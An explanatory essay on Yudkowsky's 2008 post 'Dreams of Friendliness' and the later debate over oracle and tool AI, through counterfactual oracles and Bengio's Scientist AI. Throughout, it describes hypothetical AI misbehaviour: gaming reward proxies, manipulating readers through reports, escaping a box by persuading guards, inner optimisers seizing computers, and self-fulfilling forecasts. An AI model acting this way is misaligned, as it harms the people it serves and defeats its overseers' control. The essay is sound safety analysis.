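# "Dreams of Friendliness": Yudkowsky's 2008 case against simple recipes for safe AI

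## The 2008 post: why an AI that only answers questions still needs goals and values

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Dreams of Friendliness* on 31 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In the post, he argues against a popular idea for making very capable AI safe, which is to build a system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute's purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves do so repeatedly and leave human intelligence far behind. In these debates, a superintelligence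 is the kind of machine that such a process would produce.

Yudkowsky put his hope in what he called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals cover what humans value, so that its actions turn out well for them. His sketch of such goals, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004), would have an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on the result. An oracle AI, a very capable AI meant to affect the world only by answering questions, looks far more modest. LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, credits the name "oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

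One day earlier, in *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had criticised a different short cut, an AI rewarded by human smiles. The example comes from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories* (2008). Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that more powerful machines should then take human happiness as their reward. The argument for rewarding smiles is that happy people smile, so the AI will do more of whatever makes people happy. Yudkowsky calls this qualitative reasoning, the everyday cause-and-effect thinking by which a cook knows to turn up the burner without knowing when the water will boil. He finds three problems with it.

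1. Happiness is only one cause of smiles. A weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligence could manufacture molecule-sized smiling faces, which come cheaper.
2. Nothing in nature marks the boundary of "happiness". A tiny program consisting of little more than a reward counter set to a huge number might fall inside the AI's definition.
3. Happiness is one value among many. Suppose a mother believes that her daughter is safely on her way to a distant galaxy, when in fact the ship has been lost. An AI that values only happiness has no reason ever to tell her.

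### Answering as a search

According to Yudkowsky, people who propose an oracle usually add that it "wouldn't need any goals at all". His reply begins with the rarity of good answers. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Yudkowsky's, there are 27^1000, or about 10^1431, possible answers of a thousand characters using twenty-six letters and a space. Suppose, very generously, that 10^1000 of these strings would be good answers to some hard question, such as how to stop a particular cancer. A machine that printed characters at random would succeed only about once in 10^431 attempts. A machine that succeeds regularly must therefore contain something that steers towards the good strings. Yudkowsky calls anything of this kind an optimisation process, meaning a process that reliably finds rare outcomes ranking high by some standard, among very many possible ones. An optimisation process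 is more powerful if it can reliably find a smaller set of outcomes.

The AI also has to steer while it is working towards an answer. To say anything useful about the cancer, it has to choose which observations to take in, what to keep of them, and which lines of thought to follow or drop. Each choice has a great many options, and few of them help. In the case that interested Yudkowsky, the AI also rewrites its own source code until it becomes superintelligent. So the goal of answering questions leads to subgoals of finding better problem-solving methods, improving its code and gathering more information. He does not mind if someone prefers a word other than "goal", but there has to be pressure towards a narrow target, whatever it is called.

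Yudkowsky thinks many people find a goal-free oracle plausible because answering a question doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. When someone asks the time and a passer-by says "7:30", the passer-by isn't aware of a desire like wanting a promotion or a cookie. Yet the passer-by did want to answer, at least implicitly, and could do so only with a watch (a highly engineered object bought with money), the skill of head-turning learned in infancy, and a brain that evolved over a very long time. People don't notice these things when they answer. So when they predict an oracle's behavior by consulting their own minds, they find no sense of striving and conclude that question-answering can be separated from everything that makes it possible.

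The post's fourth problem is that stories about AI tend to contain steps that the storyteller has filled in by empathy. Yudkowsky had already warned of this habit in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft book chapter. Using one's own brain as a model of another mind works tolerably between humans because their brains share a design, but there is no reason to expect it to work for an optimisation process with a different design. His example in the post is the thought that an AI which must cooperate to get a cookie will now be cooperative. The AI's training covers whatever actually produced the cookie, which may not be what the speaker would count as cooperating.

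According to LessWrong's summary, the post shows that all oracles will be "agent-like", where an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. In the summary's version of the argument, few of the many things an oracle could believe are correct, so something must select the correct ones. That something has correct belief as its goal, and more computing power would serve the goal, so the oracle might turn all the matter outside its box into computers and kill everyone in the process. The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. The second half needs a further premise, that the process which selects among beliefs also selects among actions in the world, and does so for the sake of its beliefs. The post moves rather quickly from selecting beliefs to selecting actions, by way of the "subgoal" of acquiring information. Shane Legg, who later co-founded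 DeepMind, questioned this step in the comments.

### Consequences that nobody asked about

Yudkowsky next asks what else an oracle would do if it had the goal of answering questions and a powerful search behind it. Problem 5 is that people who reason in everyday stories picture only the normal course of events, in which every part works as usual and nothing outside the story interferes. This works well enough for ordinary objects such as kettles. As a warning, he offers natural selection, which optimised humans by one criterion, the replication of their genes, and produced creatures with drives of their own who have altered much of the Earth's land surface. The example shows that a simple criterion can produce a complex result, but it is a single case, without a designer who might have taken care, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

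The post also briefly describes a version of the smile problem for oracles. An AI with the goal "answer as many user questions as possible" would score very well in a universe full of tiny users who ask tiny questions and get fast answers that take few resources.

But Yudkowsky's main concern in this part of the post is a more mundane failure, in which the oracle works and people use it. A full Friendly AI predicts the consequences of its actions and avoids plans whose results people would hate. An oracle whose only goal is to answer accurately doesn't check for such results. If people ask it for the cheapest way to make a drug, it will give them the cheapest way, and if that method has a terrible side effect they didn't ask about, they have to notice it themselves. They would be using human foresight to direct powers that no human could have invented. Yudkowsky compares them to politicians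 who control nuclear weapons they could never have designed.

Supporters of oracles already knew of these objections. Michael Wilson had remarked on a mailing list in 2005 that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality through them. In his reply, *Re: Passive AI* (2005), Bostrom accepts that the right to ask questions would need strict limits, and that a foolish asker could do great harm. But he points out that somebody will control the first very capable AI in any case, and that a foolish group with no oracle would presumably build a dangerous world-changing AI directly. A wise group could use an oracle to learn the consequences of various actions before taking any of them. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about human users, since that complaint applies to every powerful technology, but it doesn't address whether anyone can build the oracle in the first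 place.

### FAI-completeness

Bostrom hoped, among other things, to ask an oracle for advice on building more ambitious AI. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require solving the whole of AI. By analogy, a task is FAI-complete if nobody can do it without also solving the whole problem of Friendly AI. LessWrong's *Fai-Complete* defines it as a problem whose solution is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. Yudkowsky imagines an oracle that correctly answers the typed question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" Anyone could create a Friendly AI by copying out the code and running it, so building this oracle is essentially no easier than building Friendly AI. If the oracle knows what is right well enough to write that code, it is also unclear why it should wait for humans to think of the questions.

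Problem 6 is more general. Clever schemes for passing the difficulty to the AI tend to run into it again, "concealed in Step 2 of the proposal". In one such scheme, Step 1 is to build an oracle and Step 2 is to ask it for a Friendly AI. Self-improvement raises the same difficulty, because an oracle that rewrites itself a billion times must still be an oracle at the end, and keeping a goal fixed through those rewrites was already a central problem of Friendly AI.

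The argument is valid, but it applies only to oracles that answer one particular question correctly, which is a narrower scope than people have sometimes assumed. It does not cover an oracle that predicts how proteins fold and replies "unknown" to everything about right and wrong, or one that offers partial advice that human researchers can check. The latter is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. According to LessWrong, MIRI later made the much wider claim that any safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete. Muehlhauser (2012) argued in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* that the various oracle proposals are each either unsafe or FAI-complete. The typed question does not establish these claims, which need separate support.

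A system might also contain a solution that its builders lack. Teachers sometimes produce students who can prove what the teachers cannot, and an oracle might likewise learn what "right" means to people without anyone having written it down. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that such an oracle would be as great an achievement as a Friendly AI, but not that its builders must use the same method. They would, however, have serious trouble knowing whether to trust its answer, because somebody who cannot write the code of an AI that always does the right thing would struggle to recognise that code on a print-out.

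### The AI that must have no effects

The last part of *Dreams of Friendliness* follows a conversation that Yudkowsky says he has had in one form or another many times. The other party offers to keep the AI in a sealed box, from which it can only talk. Yudkowsky answers that people are not secure systems either, and points to his AI-box experiment, in which he played a confined AI and some of those guarding him agreed to let him out. Very well, says the other party: give the AI the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, and attach infinite negative utility to any other effect. (A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as possible.)

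An AI's thinking is a physical process that affects its surroundings. Electrons move through its transistors, and if it has a hard drive, the spinning parts pull very slightly on everything nearby, enough to shift objects outside the room by about the width of a neutron. Even shifts this small can matter, because small disturbances grow in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, and moving a few molecules today can change the weather later.

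It helps to write the goal out. Let u(a) be the value of the answer that action a produces, let p(a) be the probability that a has a forbidden effect, and let L be the size of the penalty. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a) = u(a) − p(a) × L.

With L infinite, any p(a) above zero makes the expression minus infinity. p(a) is above zero for everything the AI could do, since even switching itself off moves some electrons. A careful answer with a one in 10^30 chance of a forbidden effect therefore scores the same as a reckless one with a one in two chance. No action ranks above any other, so the goal gives the AI no basis for choosing. Its choice would then depend on accidents of programming, such as which option comes first in a list.

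Even a finite penalty has no influence on the AI's choices if "effect" means any physical effect. In that case p(a) equals 1 for every action, so the AI incurs the same penalty L whatever it does and behaves as though the rule did not exist. For the rule to change the AI's behaviour, the designer has to say which effects count. A limit on size fails because small effects grow. A better rule would forbid only the effects that the AI foresees and steers towards. That would exclude chaotic effects such as those on the weather, which Yudkowsky himself concedes may not be easy to control. But this rule is much more complicated than "no effects", and somebody has to define "steers towards" for a machine that may think very differently from its makers.

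Yudkowsky admits that the proposal he has chosen here is silly, though he had heard people make it in earnest. Bostrom offered a more sensible version in 2005. He would tell the oracle to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, by shuffling electrons in these circuits and consulting these sources of information, and to print ten pages. This version has no infinite penalty, and it restricts the means the AI may use instead of forbidding all side effects. Bostrom thought, plausibly, that it looked easier to specify than "humanity's extrapolated volition", but he said that he had no settled opinion on whether to prefer an oracle. He also said that the benefits depended on our being able to "specify safe rules" against crude disasters such as converting the universe into computing hardware. The two men disagree less than one might expect, since both think that everything depends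 on the rules, and Yudkowsky thinks that writing them is most of the work.

His reason is problem 7, which he suggests may be the deepest. Humans see a world of objects with labels and properties, like a data file in which a field named "smile" reads yes or no. Hibbard's protest, which Yudkowsky reproduces in *Magical Categories*, was that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than any human and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard is surely right about the kinds of faces people have met. But a recogniser can agree with humans on every case in its training and still draw the boundary elsewhere in cases no human has imagined. It would then be applying a different category, not making a mistake. Someone who forbids "effects" also assumes that the AI shares their category, because they picture effects as rays that the machine emits and can switch off.

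The goal of an oracle contains several such labels. The oracle must affect the outside world only by answering the programmers' questions in the way the programmers meant them. If the AI answers with a program and the programmers run it, did the AI answer a question or act on the world? If an intruder types a question, is the intruder a programmer? People settle such cases with a great deal of shared understanding that is not found in physics. A superintelligence might also divide the world into categories that humans have not discovered. Yudkowsky notes that humans once did not know they were made of cells. He concludes that Friendly AI has no "nontechnical solution", meaning one that consists only of everyday stories about what leads to what and guesses about how an AI would feel.

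### What Yudkowsky concedes

"I'm not saying that you couldn't build an Oracle," Yudkowsky writes, but he argues that giving it the right goal is itself a large problem of Friendly AI. In the comments, a reader asks whether it would be worthwhile to make the first Friendly AI an oracle, or whether this would only add something like two bits of safety to the fifty that the theory already provides. Yudkowsky replies that he reconsiders the question every year or so because Bostrom thinks the idea may be important, and Bostrom is one of the few people with whom he does not disagree lightly. He insists on the name "Friendly Oracle AI" because its builders would still have to do all the theoretical work.

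He described the best version of such a machine to another reader, whom he addresses as Peter. Its builders have guaranteed that its goals survive self-improvement and have taught it what "should" means. It checks the distant effects of its answers and can refuse to give one. He leaves open whether restricting it to answering questions would then still add much safety. A third commenter suggested that it would, because a bug that would be fatal in an unrestricted AI might be survivable in one that only talks, and the oracle could point out the bug when its makers showed it their plans for the next system. That is a decent reason, provided the bug doesn't corrupt the oracle's answers.

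### Which claims need a superintelligence

Parts of Yudkowsky's case depend on his assumption that the machine rewrites itself until it far surpasses human beings. An oracle whose program never changes does not have to preserve its goal through a billion modifications. A system can convert outside matter into computers only if it can reach that matter. The argument about typing in a question about code does not apply to a machine too limited to answer the question. The mismatch between human and machine categories should be worst where the machine has advanced beyond human science.

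Much of the rest carries over to weaker systems. Good answers to hard questions are rare, so any system that gives them must depend on a search, though that search may have happened while the builders were making the system rather than while it answers. The arithmetic of the infinite penalty holds for any machine that maximises expected utility, however limited. A program can persuade the person reading its output without superhuman knowledge of physics. People also misjudge quite simple software when they use empathy to guess how it works.

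In the smile post, Yudkowsky claimed that many bad safety schemes would appear to work while the AI was weaker than humans and would fail only once it was stronger, when it was too late to correct them. If so, good behavior from a weak oracle is little evidence for either side, since Yudkowsky and his critics both expect it. A weak system that already finds an unwanted way to score well is stronger evidence. It supports Yudkowsky, though his argument didn't require such failures to appear this early, and his critics would have to explain why greater ability should make the problem go away.

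## The case for AI as a tool without goals, and Yudkowsky's reply

Good answers to hard questions require a search, but Yudkowsky's post leaves open what kind. In the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*, Shane Legg proposed a very simple one. His safe oracle would use an algorithm to combine data into one huge probability distribution, which records how likely any event is given any other, and then halt. People would query it by reading off numbers, such as the chance of a drought next summer if this winter is dry. It would not try to obtain information or form subgoals. Legg saw the danger in its users, who might notice that the predictions would improve if the machine collected its own data, and then make that small change.

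Legg called the machine "a really fancy version of GZIP", after a common program for compressing files. The comparison rests on the link between compression and prediction in information theory. If a model gives the next symbol in a file probability p, the ideal code for that symbol is log₂(1/p) bits long, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a symbol with probability 1/1024 takes ten. A program that assigns higher probabilities to the symbols that actually come next can write the file in fewer bits, so anyone who builds a better compressor has also built a better predictor. GZIP has never taken over other computers to compress files more tightly, and Legg saw no reason why a vastly larger version should.

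Yudkowsky replied by asking how the machine finds its patterns. Suppose it searches through arbitrary programs and keeps whichever ones predict past data best. It finds one that far outperforms everything in its library because it contains a self-improving AI, or because it has used the machine's internet connection to take over unguarded computers. People now call such an AI an inner optimiser, meaning a goal-seeking process that arises unintended inside a program produced by training or search. Yudkowsky also asked whether the oracle could describe what a typical unfriendly AI would do. If it could, its model of the world might have to contain a running copy of one, which could exploit flaws in the surrounding software or manipulate the reader through its output.

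This shows only that such a thing could happen. A hidden agent uses up computing time that a plain predictor could use for predicting, and it can't take over without a connection to the outside. One commenter expected to be able to use a theorem prover to search all compression programs for provably efficient ones without ever creating an AI that seized the internet. Still, the builders can't tell from good predictions alone what is producing them.

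Legg granted that running arbitrary compression code could be a problem. He meant something simpler, like context tree weighting. That method counts how often each symbol has followed each run of symbols, up to a maximum length, and blends the forecasts from shorter and longer runs. From English text it would learn that "u" nearly always follows "q". It doesn't write new programs, so an inner optimiser can't arise, however big the computer.

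Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine could infer Newton's laws. If not, it fell well short of what he meant by an oracle. Legg guessed that plain context tree weighting could not, but that a machine using a support vector machine (a standard method for fitting patterns to data) might approximate the effect of the laws in its predictions. The difference matters most in cases unlike those in the data. A machine that has fitted a pattern to a million cannon shots can predict where the next one will land, but a person who knows Newton's laws can also work out the orbit of a moon. Legg pointed out that even crude pattern-finding can be profitable. The investor Jim Simons had made $3 billion the previous year from a company that used computers to find statistical patterns in markets.

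Legg accepted that his machine might not count as a true oracle. He made a larger concession to a commenter named Vladimir, who suggested that a system might become invasive once it could model its own hardware and the outside world as parts of the same computation, since computing outside the box would then be just another way of running its algorithm. Legg found this plausible and said that the line between such systems and GZIP "might be very thin". He still claimed that some useful predictors have no tendency to act, and Yudkowsky's replies do not refute this. They cast doubt on the more ambitious claim that a method could be rich enough to do original science and still too limited to contain a program with its own aims.

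Denis Bider, in the same thread, asked why anyone would build a self-improving AI at all. He wanted to remove the motivated part of intelligence and keep the part that helps a user make sense of large amounts of data, which he regarded as Google with better algorithms. "It's a tool," he wrote. His best argument is that a self-improving AI needs technology good enough at making sense of things to improve itself, so people will have to develop that technology first. They could then use it themselves and stay in charge of each improvement. This argument holds only if the sense-making part can work without the motivated part.

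### Showing the best action instead of taking it

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the fullest case that an AI could be very capable without being an agent. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. A LessWrong reader reposted part of it as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky complained that the institute assumed very capable AI would be an agent. *Dreams of Friendliness* was the closest thing he had seen to a public discussion of the alternative, but he found its key passage, on why an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think, "vague". In particular, he thought it didn't account for ordinary software, which already optimises without acting on the result.

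Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores many possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky accepted that a utility function could be fitted to the program's behaviour, as it could to any behaviour. But he said that no single quantity drives everything the program does, and that it has no reason to trick the driver.

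A tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense, works out and displays options without carrying them out, and has no goal of its own. It starts as an agent does, by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instruction to execute. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before taking any. He contrasted his tool with the oracles he had seen the institute discuss, which were either hostile agents confined in a box or agents carefully designed with the goal of being helpful. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no goal that could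 lead it to disguise the result.

Karnofsky had sketched the program a year earlier while corresponding with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) called it the "Google Maps AGI" in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle roughly any intellectual task.

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
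2. For every possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome with the utility function and keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action, with an interface for exploring its consequences.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected scientists to work out how humans turn data into predictions and then run the same method on better hardware. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic in this way, practically overnight and without rewriting their own code.

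### Self-improvement, data and the "master" program

Many of the people Karnofsky talked to believed that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a process must produce an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He noted that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" so far. He also argued that programmers could put a tool through a self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of ability, and produced a new tool. And he expected that any software able to improve itself in the relevant way would already be able to serve as a powerful tool.

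Others worried that a tool would gather more data to score its options better. Karnofsky answered that D is fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what it would collect and why, and a person decides. He allowed for a few simple actions that programmers had approved in advance, such as querying Google, and for dropping human review of particular steps once experience had shown that they worked as intended. This is a sensible way to introduce any machine, but it gradually makes the tool more like an agent.

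Tallinn worried mainly that the change from tool to agent could easily be made all at once. Somebody could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best next move towards some goal and carries it out. His example was a program that queries it for which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the Google Maps AGI would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried most about a person using it to take control of the world. But he thought Friendly AI research would do little about that, because a greedy user wouldn't apply it and a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people wouldn't need it.

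Karnofsky and Tallinn made no more progress on the prediction function, which Tallinn called "a rug" that hid all the potential issues. Tallinn asked how an oracle would handle a really hard question, such as whether a given program ever halts, and what would guarantee that the effort to answer it had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky replied only that this was a reasonable question for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. He saw prediction as a calculation like any other, and people routinely predict the results of actions without performing them. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as the claim that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. He put the chance that all three were true at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary wasn't exactly his view but might be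 close enough.

### Four components that nobody had explained

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He counted four "magical" components in the Google Maps AGI, meaning parts whose workings nobody had described. One determines what the user wants, another models the world well enough to predict the results of actions, a third finds a good plan without trying every possible plan, and the last explains the plan to the user.

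The words "every possible action" in Karnofsky's pseudocode conceal the need for a planner. Even the real Google Maps doesn't check every route, and the shortcuts in its search partly determine which route it suggests. Yudkowsky's example of a harder search is the Rubik's Cube. The prediction and the utility function are trivial, because anyone can calculate what a given series of turns will do and success is clearly defined, but the search is hard. A cube allows eighteen turns at each step, so there are about 10^25 sequences of twenty turns, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need some 400 million years. According to Yudkowsky, it took mathematicians and programmers fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves every position in at most twenty.

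People found such solutions by studying the structure of the problem and inventing a better algorithm. No human brain finds them with its native ability to plan. Yudkowsky concludes that a tool able to improve on humanity's best efforts must do original computer science and write its own code. This is a good argument against expecting superhuman plans from copying the brain's method of prediction onto faster hardware. It doesn't show that the resulting machine would be an agent, since a program can write code and hand it over. But a planner that invents and runs new programs is open to the objection Yudkowsky had made to Legg, that nobody knows what those programs contain.

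### Choosing what to tell the user

Explanation was the most contentious component. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky supposes that after taking a dozen answers on faith, the users will ask for plans they can understand, so the program will have to predict how they will interpret its words.

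To show what could then go wrong, he borrows an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that the patient will inevitably die soon, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The report scores perfectly because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.

The machine in this story differs from Karnofsky's, as a little notation shows. Let U be the user's utility function, a an action and r a report. Karnofsky's tool finds

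a* = the action a that maximises U(outcome if someone carries out a),

and then displays a* in some fixed way. Bur's machine finds

r* = the report r that maximises U(outcome if the user reads r).

Only the second calculation rewards manipulation. Karnofsky drew this distinction in the comments, where he proposed a program that would compute a plan, print it and answer questions about its effects, using fixed algorithms "not driven by a utility function". People would inspect the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means. He based the proposal on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, because AIXI was unusually precise.

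Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was a poor basis for such a tool. AIXI predicts its sensory input using every program that could have generated it, and those programs may represent the world in terms that nobody can read. In its standard form, its goal can also refer only to its input, not to anything outside. His next objection applies to other designs as well. If two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house but one would destroy her music collection, the machine might not mention the music. Every action has far too many effects for anyone to read a complete list, so the program must know a good deal about what people value to pick out the ones worth mentioning. Karnofsky's fixed display therefore avoids the problem in the suicidal patient example, but it could still omit the music collection. Omitting something is a milder failure than manipulating the reader, but it can be just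 as fatal if the plan is big enough.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to a similar view in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argued that the most efficient plan will be a long series of instructions to fund this laboratory and email that politician, rather than one that reads "kill all humans", so people will depend entirely on the summary. They also can't train the summariser by comparing its summaries of such plans, because they don't know what the plans really do. Armstrong rated a tool as slightly safer than a free agent. One of his commenters objected that he had confused the two calculations above, because a tool reports the plans with the highest scores regardless of whether anyone adopts them.

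Karnofsky was not persuaded that explaining an AI's advice would be so hard. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't work the way he thinks either, but its map still lets him understand its advice. He added that software developers had repeatedly solved such problems by building, inspecting and adjusting. Yudkowsky dismissed this as "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its favourite set of past cases and declares that the new case belongs to it. His counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for finding out, but neither of them checked whether this was so.

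### A dispute about specialists and scope

Karnofsky also argued that a tool would make the institute's work pointless, either because nobody would need Friendly AI or because the tool would help people solve the problem far faster. Yudkowsky rejected this claim most firmly. Whether a machine acts or advises, he wrote, somebody has to build its model of the world and locate the user within that model. He compared the claim that Friendly AI researchers can work only on agents to saying that an expert in selling oranges could not sell bananas. Leaving out self-modification would remove one part of the work, he wrote, and he thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone could build a smarter-than-human oracle that way. He also thought these specialists should be the ones to consider whether to build a tool or an agent.

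Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had answered a narrower proposal than the one Karnofsky made. Karnofsky had asked the institute to investigate a wide range of possible systems. Yudkowsky had picked out the most powerful, those that do original research and model their users, and shown that these could be dangerous. Google Maps does neither, so his objections don't apply to it. He had also spent a good part of his reply arguing that few leading AI researchers had thought of tool AI as the obvious solution. That explains why the institute had not discussed it, but it is no reason to avoid discussing it now. The complaint is fair, but Karnofsky needed a powerful tool for his own argument, since a route planner will not make research on Friendly AI obsolete. The systems most worth investigating lie in between, powerful enough to speed up science but without a model of the person reading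 their output, and he and Yudkowsky barely discussed them in their 2012 exchange.

Karnofsky never said how a tool would choose which effects to report, or what would keep a hard calculation free of side effects. Yudkowsky acknowledged leaving some of Karnofsky's points unanswered. His reply doesn't address the self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, and he admitted that he hadn't made much progress in specifying what people gain by approving an AI's suggestion before anything happens. The gap is awkward because the appeal of a tool rests on that approval.

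*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) was the last major statement of the idea before chatbots came into wide use, and it is now mainly of historical interest. It described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, in which agency is optional. AI would speed up AI research by automating its separate tasks, so rapid improvement would not require a machine that rewrites itself. Drexler also argued that a system can optimise its advice without optimising it to win acceptance, which is again the distinction between a* and r*. He still expected ample risks, including services that help people build dangerous agents, and he thought the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

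## Attempts to design a safe oracle, from Armstrong and Bostrom to Scientist AI

Yudkowsky thought an oracle would be almost as hard to build as a Friendly AI, while Karnofsky thought a tool would be much easier. Other researchers accepted most of Yudkowsky's warnings but still tried to design an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed various ways of controlling one and concluded that it "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Bostrom took a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought an oracle gives its builders more means of control than a free agent does, but also gives great power to whoever asks the questions. He was less keen on tools, because a search powerful enough to find plans that people can't find may turn up plans that nobody wanted, or begin to behave like an agent. He suspected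 it would be better to build an agent on purpose than by accident.

### An oracle that gains nothing from its readers

Even an accurate oracle can do damage if its forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose a government asks an oracle how likely a shaky bank is to fail this month. If the oracle announces 40%, most depositors stay calm and the bank has a 40% chance of failing. If it announces 99%, they all withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are correct once people have heard them. But a forecast of q that comes true with probability q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.24 for the 40% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast. An oracle whose makers reward it for accuracy therefore scores better by causing a run on the bank.

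Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which they called a counterfactual oracle. After the machine has written its answer, a random device occasionally seals the answer so that nobody reads it. Only then does the machine receive a score, which automatic equipment calculates by comparing the sealed answer with what actually happened:

reward = accuracy of the answer, if nobody reads it; 0 otherwise.

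The reward is zero if somebody reads the answer, so the machine can't gain anything by influencing readers. Its best strategy is to give the probability that the bank would fail without a forecast, say 10%.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so the government doesn't learn what will happen once the forecast is public. The method also needs questions whose answers someone can check later without the oracle's help, so it works better for predicting share prices than for designing new drugs. The machine still has the goal of getting a high score, and the argument assumes that it can't pursue this goal by some other route, such as tampering with the random device.

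### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build an oracle that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues called it Scientist AI and compared it to the oracles that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied. They argue that a dangerous AI agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the actions to reporting probabilities, and is meant to prevent goals from arising.

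One part of the system proposes theories to explain the data, giving more weight to those that are short and fit well. A neural network then estimates the probability of any statement by averaging over the theories rather than relying on one. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. The system could help scientists by suggesting experiments that would best distinguish between rival theories, which people would then carry out. Legg's passive predictor also had no goals, but it only counted patterns. Bengio wants theories rich enough for original science, and Yudkowsky expected trouble from systems capable of that.

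LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing the design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a partly formal argument that the design's central component, the Predictor, is unlikely to turn out dangerous.

### "Someone claimed X"

Today's language models first learn to continue human text and then to give answers that human raters like. Bengio objects to both stages. People write with goals in mind, so a system that imitates them may acquire goals too, and a system that depends on raters for its reward learns to please them. Imitation is also a poor way to learn what is true, because a language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns only that people write such things.

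The Predictor would learn from two kinds of records. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proved theorem. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source made a particular statement at a particular time. For instance, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record of this statement is true because it contains only the fact that the website made it.

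For every such claim, the system must also consider a separate variable for whether the claim is true. The Predictor isn't given this variable's value and has to estimate it from how well each possibility explains the records. A round Earth explains satellite pictures, time zones and the contents of most textbooks, while a flat Earth would need a separate explanation for each. The society's false belief explains its website. A user who then enters "the Earth is flat" should get the probability that this is true, not the probability that someone would say it.

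Outside mathematics and science, however, most records are communication acts. The Predictor must therefore learn what a plain factual statement means in areas where it has seen few or no confirmed facts. Bengio and colleagues treat its success at this as an assumption that needs testing. They argue that a wrong meaning would fit badly with the paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements in the data. That argument is reasonable for cases the data cover, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry in *Magical Categories* about cases no human has imagined, since no record covers them. The 2026 paper also sets requirements for the software that sorts the records but gives no algorithm for it.

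### What training may not reward

The next problem is that a predictor may act to make its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. LawZero hopes to remove this incentive from its Predictor through consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a model for what its answers cause in the world.

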